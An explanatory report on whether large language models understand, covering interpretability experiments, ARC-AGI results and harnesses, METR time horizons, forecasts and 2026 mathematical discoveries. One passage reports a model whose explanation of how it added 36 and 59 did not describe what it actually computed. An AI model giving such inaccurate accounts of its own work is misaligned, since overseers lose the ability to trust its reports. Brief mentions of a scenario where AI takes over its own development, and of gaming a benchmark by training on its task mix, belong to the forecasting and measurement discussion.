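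Gottlieb and colleagues don't believe that the models reason, however. They suspect that the models, if they think at all, only associate, as a person does when the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind. Their test is whether reasons can change the step from one thought to the next, as they can in an inference but not in an association. For example, someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, feels nauseous when they smell it. Telling them that the fish had been poisoned, and that lutefisk itself is harmless, won't stop the nausea. An association weakens only through repeated exposure to one item without the other, or through a new association of the opposite kind, such as a reward in place of a punishment.

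They then go through the ways of changing a language model:

- Further training on text works like repeated exposure. A model that has read only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues "sleep" with "furiously". After reading Wikipedia it continues with something like "peacefully".
- Training on human ratings works like reward and punishment.
- Changing the randomness of the output affects everything at once, like an electrode in the brain, so it reveals nothing about a particular transition.
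- Talking to the model looks like giving it reasons, but the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its parameters. So it can't acquire a new belief from the conversation, and without a belief it can't act for a reason.

The case depends almost entirely on the last of these. They admit that learning within a conversation doesn't look much like associative learning. In their example, a model sees that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and works out that 4 goes with 9. Their answer assumes that beliefs must last. But a person with severe amnesia who can't retain a new fact until the next day can still follow an argument and change their mind because of it. If that counts as responding to reasons, a language model's fixed parameters don't show that it is unable to do the same.

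### A board, a state capital and a rhyme

All of these arguments include assumptions about what goes on inside a model. Since about 2022, researchers have been able to check some of those assumptions.

In an early and influential experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never saw a board or the rules. In Othello each move can flip the opponent's discs, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a probe, a second small network that takes the first one's internal activity as input, and found that they could use it to identify which squares held black or white discs. When they altered the activity so that it represented a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board,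 which showed that the network used this information to make its predictions. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training on sequences can't produce any model of what the sequences are about.

Othello is much simpler than the real world, and a board position may be easier to recover from text than anything about bears. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of it from 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept. After tracing how the features influenced each other, they suppressed or inserted features in the original model to test their findings.

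Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities. When the researchers traced its computation, they found that features for Texas became active before it answered, alongside a more direct shortcut. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

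In another test, the model received a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different target word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. So even a network that produces one token at a time can prepare for words that come much later.

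In another test the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers could separately change the operation from "opposite" to "synonym", the word from "small" to "hot", or the language, and the model then gave the appropriate word. This bears on Gottlieb and colleagues' proposal because an operation that works on different words in different languages looks more like a rule than an association. The step from Dallas to Texas, by contrast, could be an association, like the one from Paris to France. But Gottlieb and colleagues cite other research according to which such networks have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically, so the question remains open.

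To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the answer and separately worked out that the last digit must be 5. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. This explanation would be plausible from a human, but it did not describe what the model had done.

Lindsey and colleagues stress that these examples are selected successes. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in one small model from 2024, but not how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

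### Orbits without gravity

The best evidence that large language models do not understand comes from a model trained to predict the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

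Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in systems it had not seen. The researchers then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had in effect discovered this law should need only a few examples to learn the new task.

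The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best described them and got nonsense. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which omits distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. The task was feasible, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

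Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, where their network's preferred move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But when they trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks' boards often contained errors that did not change which moves were legal. The networks had apparently learned just enough about the board to get the moves right. Training on moves still helped with a new task, saying which player had more discs. The network trained on moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

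In a small additional test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. They mostly did badly, although any of them could have stated Newton's law. But the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found why the orbit model had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training the network had no information about which positions were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise to the training data. The network then represented the ellipses almost perfectly. When they let it see only the last two positions rather than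 a hundred, it represented the gravitational force instead, again almost perfectly. Their test was easier than the original in one respect, because their sun always had the same mass.

So this kind of network can represent forces. But it did so only after the researchers restricted its input, and the version that fitted ellipses made better predictions. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't by itself favour the deeper explanation. Still, a network that fits ellipses has learned real structure in the data, so "parrot" is a poor description of it too.

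*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes using an internal map from making a new one. In its example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports about the connections between places in a new environment. One draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No test on the first map could have revealed this difference. On this view, the Othello experiment shows that a network can use an internal map, but finding out whether it can make a new one from unfamiliar evidence requires a separate test.

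### Beliefs without a human mind

If the arguments against mental states fail, that doesn't show that the models have any. On some theories, a belief is just an internal state that represents something as being so and affects behaviour as beliefs usually do. A language model could have beliefs in that sense without having experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues defend this position, which they call modest inflationism, but are much more cautious about consciousness. A critic may object that this makes the claim true by weakening the word "belief". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the weaker state is a real kind of mental state, and that human belief may involve something more. The Texas features are a fair candidate for this weaker state, since they represent something and changing them changes the answer.

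Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Their thesis, as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which knows, believes and desires things. They argue that observers can make sense of what a chatbot does only by attributing many connected states of this kind to it. They also contrast it with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which soon stops seeming like a speaker in conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that language models, too, can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that even a perfectly consistent conversation wouldn't prove the attributions correct, because a better performance might simply produce a stronger illusion. This second objection has force against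 an argument from conversation alone, but much less against one that includes experiments on a model's internal workings.

### What the arguments imply about ability

Searle's Chinese room argument implies nothing about what language models can do. He stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so no achievement by a model could count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to lower a forecast of economic growth.

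The octopus argument implies that a system trained only on text will fail in situations unlike those in the text. The bear example no longer illustrates this prediction, because people have written plenty about fending off bears and current models give sensible advice on it. The prediction may hold better for skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to press when sanding an old table. Even there, it applies less to a model that also learns from images and from the results of its actions.

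The claim that language models are parrots could mean that they can only recombine familiar phrases. In that case they should fail on problems that nobody has solved, but their results in research mathematics are strong evidence against this. The claim could also mean only that models produce text without intending to communicate, which doesn't imply any limit on their abilities.

Stoljar and Zhang's conclusion doesn't set one either. ChatGPT can give correct answers whether or not it reaches them by thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the human visual system makes inferences that the person looking does not make. A system that does not reason might likewise do work that seems to require reasoning. Whatever one concludes about association, though, fixed parameters mean that a correction a user makes in conversation doesn't improve the model for the next user unless developers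 retrain it or store the correction where the model will read it.

The orbit experiment shows that a network can predict a process almost perfectly and still be of little help with a new problem that depends on the same mechanism. Its accuracy on the original task is not evidence that it will help with the new one, so anyone who wants to rely on it for the new problem has to test it on that problem.

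## How general are their abilities?

Large language models have uneven abilities, in much the same way as the orbit network. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the models understand anything, by giving a model many kinds of task, some of them unfamiliar, and seeing where it succeeds.

### Jaggedness

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in graph theory, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games that members of the public can solve. The contrast puzzled its developers, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

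Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model does very well on some tasks but fails at others that a person would find similar or easier. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, but hardly anyone who could solve those mathematics problems would find the computer tasks harder.

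Jaggedness also shows up within a single kind of task. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that models did much worse on problems with such irrelevant details than on the plain versions. Those models are now old, but a newer model was still inconsistent in a related way in 2026. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that, on a public set of grid puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed at least three puzzles at its highest effort setting that it had solved at the middle setting. Some of that is probably chance, since a model's output varies from run to run.

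Mitchell thinks language models' abilities are uneven because the models are networks trained to mimic human language. They learn by passively predicting text, whereas people are curious, actively seek information, intervene in the world to see what happens, and care about the consequences because they have bodies and a sense of self. She grants that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, but concludes from these systems' strange errors that any world models inside them "are not like ours".

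She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In autumn 2025 he said that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. In 2023 he had argued that a network trained to predict text well learns a model of the world, including people's hopes and motivations. The two remarks are compatible, because a system could understand a good deal about the world and still be bad at applying that understanding to new situations.

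Differences in training could explain part of the pattern, even if the underlying network generalises fairly well. Developers can give a model unlimited practice on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers, but much less on tasks where checking is slow or requires judgement. That would make the model strong in mathematics and weak in office software. Mitchell's account leads to a more specific prediction, that models trained on language will do badly when they have to discover the rules by acting, and the newest ARC test checks this directly.

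### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

The first two versions of Chollet's ARC benchmark consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few "before" grids with their "after" versions, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses harder rules, often several at once, but at least two people solved each of its puzzles within two attempts.

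The leading models now score close to 100 percent on both ARC-AGI tests. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the tests. The cost has also fallen quickly. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, and that the best system built around a model scored 54 percent at about $30 a puzzle. By the end of July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 61.4 percent at 4 cents a puzzle.

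High scores can come from engineering for the test. Poetiq, a company with one of the top systems in 2025, had the model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the objection that this method might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that only the puzzle solver was specialised and that the larger system was for general use. The same doubt applies to the foundation's yearly competition, in which teams run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The winning score in 2026 was 91.25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The puzzles were hidden, so memorised answers can't explain the new result, but a system tuned to this style of puzzle could still be of little use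 elsewhere.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

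To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this leaves out players who gave up, the baseline is somewhat better than typical human performance.

In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9 percent under conditions suited to its developer's software. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected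 action efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

These two sets of conditions differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for three other models, and the gaps are large:

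| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and that two settings in its own software tripled the score. The Decoder reported the foundation's reply that it used a standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions, but the adapter seems the better guide to what a product can do. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, just as the people in the baseline study could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

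A harness can also supply some of the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues wrote one that requires a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Without any change to the models' parameters, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99 percent on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13 percent to 95 percent. When a game went badly, Zeng's team ran it again with a stronger model or setting and counted the better result, which inflates the totals. Still, the models evidently had abilities in July that the official score did not reflect. Chollet would give part of the credit to the engineers who thought of the method.

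GPT-6 Astra's performance is harder to explain away like this, because its adapter gives it memory but no advice about how to play. Mitchell's prediction held in the spring of 2026 but had failed by the autumn, at least for games. Her explanation may still be right about models trained only to predict text. Current systems are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which they act and receive the results, so they are no longer purely passive learners.

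The models are still expensive to run on these games. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. The foundation paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed, so the same money would have bought more than a thousand completed games. Not all current models have caught up, either. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

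The foundation does not regard Astra as AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Much work has none of these features. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Collapse and Potemkin understanding

Two studies from 2025 argued that good scores hid shallow competence. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight to ten. They also reasoned less on the hardest puzzles than on slightly easier ones, and giving them the correct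 method didn't help.

Critics, including the researcher Alex Lawsen, found faults in the study's design. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take at least 32,767, and the models had to write out every move within a limited output length. Models could write a short program to print the moves when asked for one. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, but the models still lost marks for not solving them.

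These objections, about the output limit and impossible puzzles, don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Tower of Hanoi is very common on the internet and this river crossing is much rarer, so the model may have relied on familiarity more than on any general ability to plan.

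Later systems have largely overcome the collapse when they can write and run code. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup that allowed this, Astra played a maze game with guards and patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another for the combat rules, a third for the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. A person who had to write out 32,767 moves by hand without a mistake would also fail, and would also do better to write a program. But running code only masks the weakness, because a model may still make mistakes when it has to carry out a long procedure entirely in its own output.

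In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, including the lead researcher of the orbit study, asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then apply them. The models gave correct definitions 94 percent of the time but often failed to apply the concepts. For example, GPT-4o gave a correct explanation of the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labeled the word as not rhyming.

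The argument is that a test made for people works on a machine only if the machine makes the kinds of mistakes people make. An examiner can ask for a definition because a student who gives a good one can usually apply it. This is a sound warning about exams, and Mitchell makes the same point about bar exams and IQ tests. The word "usually" is the weak part, because some students can recite the definition of a sonnet but can't write one. The size of the gap between people and models therefore matters, and it can't be worked out from a model's failure rate alone.

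The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. High ARC scores don't show that the effect has gone, because no ARC test requires a model to define a concept and then apply it. But they are evidence against the broader suspicion that models can talk about rules but not use them. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to find the rule itself and scores only by acting on it.

### A profile of ten abilities

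Puzzle games cover only a small part of human thinking. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues is broader, with ten abilities worth up to 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. A well-educated adult is meant to score 100.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 out of 10 in vision, and zero for storing long-term memories.

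Models have since improved a lot at reasoning, so the totals are out of date. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is more durable. A system that scores zero for storing memories can't score above 90 overall, however good it becomes at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "contortions", where strength in one ability hides weakness in another. For example, a model with room for a very long text can reread everything that has happened so far, which looks like long-term memory until the text no longer fits.

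Weighting every ability equally is a choice, and so is the threshold. A company that wants proofs checked would hardly care whether a model can hear, but almost any employer would care about the memory gap, one of the two gaps critics mention most often.

### Learning from few examples

The other is the amount of experience that models need. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A child of thirteen has heard perhaps 100 million words, so the model had roughly a hundred thousand times as much language. (The child has also had thirteen years of sight and touch, and a brain shaped by evolution.)

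This figure describes how much a model needs before it is useful. The amount it then needs to learn another task is separate, and has fallen sharply. Astra averaged about half as many actions per level as the human baseline in games it had never seen. That doesn't make it the more intelligent player by Chollet's definition, which accounts for prior experience, because Astra had vastly more of it. But for someone who wants a new job done, the earlier training is already done, so only how quickly the model learns the job matters.

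Small models give some reason to think that a network could manage with far less training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, on a single graphics card. It solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test, but its training had covered every concept that test needed, and it scored only 7 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 another model trained from scratch had reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with 76 million parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. However, such networks do nothing except these puzzles, so they don't show that a system could acquire the breadth of a language model from as little data as a child gets.

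### Learning after deployment

A new employee keeps getting better at the job for months, and much of what she learns never goes into a manual. A language model's parameters don't change while it is being used, so developers give it a place to store notes instead.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on an openly available model, with no internet connection and no training of the model's parameters on the test games. An agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. The files remain after older text drops out of the model's context. Agents built this way scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, where the best models had scored below 1 percent in the spring.

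It seems fair to call that learning. The whole system plays better after an hour than at the start because of what happened in that hour. Files have an advantage over human experience, because a thousand other agents can copy them at once.

How well notes would work over a year on the job is much less certain. Frieder's entry had nine hours, and each game had only a few rules, which fit easily in a file. The harness results give a more direct reason for doubt, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower when it could keep only the notes it chose to write than when its reasoning was preserved. So even the best models fail to write down things they later need, even in games much simpler than ordinary office work. Retraining the model on each customer's experience is an alternative, but it costs more and can damage the model's existing skills.

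### Is generality the right thing to measure?

Dhar and colleagues, who would measure generality and leave intelligence out of it, put their definition into a formula:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is how likely each task is to come up. They reject both "realism", the assumption of an inner trait, and "stability", the idea that some fixed set of tasks will keep representing ability.

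The events of 2026 support the argument about stability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in less than six months, and its designers are already building a replacement. Developers come to target a fixed test, and its scores then show only how well models do on that test.

Their case against realism is weaker. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The one who looks for a general "athletic intelligence" fails because no single set of traits can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. But the example only assumes that the demands conflict. Among people, good handball players usually pick up badminton faster than most. Whether models have a comparable general ability is an empirical question, which can be studied by checking whether gains on one kind of test come with gains on others.

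A model's abilities don't always improve together. GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, yet Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a coding index it gained 2 points. This is better evidence for Dhar and colleagues than their own 2025 comparison, because it involves a much larger jump. But this is only one pair of models, and over longer periods most scores have risen together, as one would expect if something general were improving. More data, larger networks and better training could also produce that pattern without any single trait.

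They also propose a measure of how evenly a model performs. The method is to arrange tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each level, and calculate how widely the successes spread along the scale. Generality is 1 divided by that spread. The measure is meant to reward a model that handles everything up to a certain difficulty and then fails predictably, and to mark down one that fails easy tasks while solving hard ones, which is the trouble with jaggedness.

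This formula for generality can score a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 10, the first scores about 3.5 and the second about 0.11, because the second model's successes cover more of the scale. The weaker model therefore counts as thirty times as general, so the score means little unless it is reported with the average. The difficulty scale is also a problem. If people rank the tasks by difficulty, a model's successes look scattered partly because the tasks that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people.

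The average depends on Q, which has to be chosen because it can't be observed. Current models will seem extremely general if the tasks come mainly from mathematics and programming, and much less so if they include a year of learning on the job or repairs to old plumbing. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same problem with its weights. Dropping the word "intelligence" doesn't solve this problem, but it does make the choice easier to see and to argue about. An accountancy firm, for example, can choose tasks from accountancy that take as long as its real work does.

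## How have predictions from each view turned out?

People on either side can usually explain a test result after the fact, so a forecast written beforehand is a fairer test of a view, as long as it was specific enough to be proved wrong. In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis published an unusually specific forecast for the sceptical side, *A Bear Case*. A month later the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI takes over its own development by the end of 2027. Enough time has passed to check much of both.

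### What Ruthenis predicted

Ruthenis thinks that language models are very good at problems whose solutions are in their training data, and at close neighbours of those problems, but at little else. In his view they seem to generalise further because people have a poor idea of what the training data contains. He made several predictions on this basis:

- Reinforcement learning will not carry over in any meaningful way beyond domains where answers are easy to check. It will produce reliable tools for particular settings, and these will fail elsewhere.
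- Agents will lose track of long tasks, and software agents will break down once a program becomes complex enough.
- Reports of models making innovations on their own will turn out to be misleading or selective.
- In the 2030s language models will be "very useful tools that found their niches", and no more than that.

He still expects someone to find a different route to AGI, probably in the 2030s, and thinks that by default it would kill everyone. He didn't expect mathematics to be "solved", but wrote that if it was, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

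Nobody can judge the claim about the 2030s yet. Ruthenis also expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps", which looks wrong after GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. But his prediction was about ever larger training runs on text, and much of the progress since has come from reinforcement learning.

### How long a task can a model finish?

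The best evidence about agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a large set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. For each model METR fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

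P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. The number b sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Together these imply about a one-in-four chance of success on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

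Horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-2's was two seconds in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes in early 2025, according to an emptysqua.re review of METR's original paper. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes at the end of 2025, a figure mentioned in AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending, but it hasn't slowed yet.

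The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

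METR has the least data on long tasks. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, so its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The early data were also sparse in places. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours came from six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised its model's score by training on such contests.

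Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the growth since 2025 more impressive, because nearly all of it was above 30 minutes.

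Ruthenis complained in 2025 that METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy. METR largely agrees. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. It also says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than to what someone who knows the project could do.

Even so, his prediction about agents has turned out badly. The task length that METR measures has grown from 50 minutes to a working week, nearly fiftyfold, in under two years. A typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Ruthenis expected agents to fail at this, and memorising more solutions doesn't explain their success well. His other example was game-playing agents that get stuck in loops, but GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon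 FireRed.

His prediction about reinforcement learning has done better. METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most people couldn't design a useful evaluation either, so the philosophy task is the fairer comparison. Faisal adds that OpenAI has found the same gap in its own data.

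But Ruthenis went further and said that models would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside the settings they had trained for. The ARC-AGI-3 games were designed to be unfamiliar, and the best models now play them more efficiently than people do. Reinforcement learning evidently carries over to new kinds of task when success is easy to check, but there is much less evidence that it does when success is a matter of judgment.

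### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

Until early 2026, there was good evidence that reports of AI innovation were selective. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. People had also chosen the problems, and Ruthenis had argued about an earlier case that picking a problem with an easy gain was about 90 percent of the work.

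In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, wrote that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

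By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about which systems of polynomial formulas have an inverse of the same kind. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

Models have also made discoveries in computer science. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. They need very slightly fewer than n log n steps for n data points, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects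 every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In a statement Aaronson relays in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three say that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.

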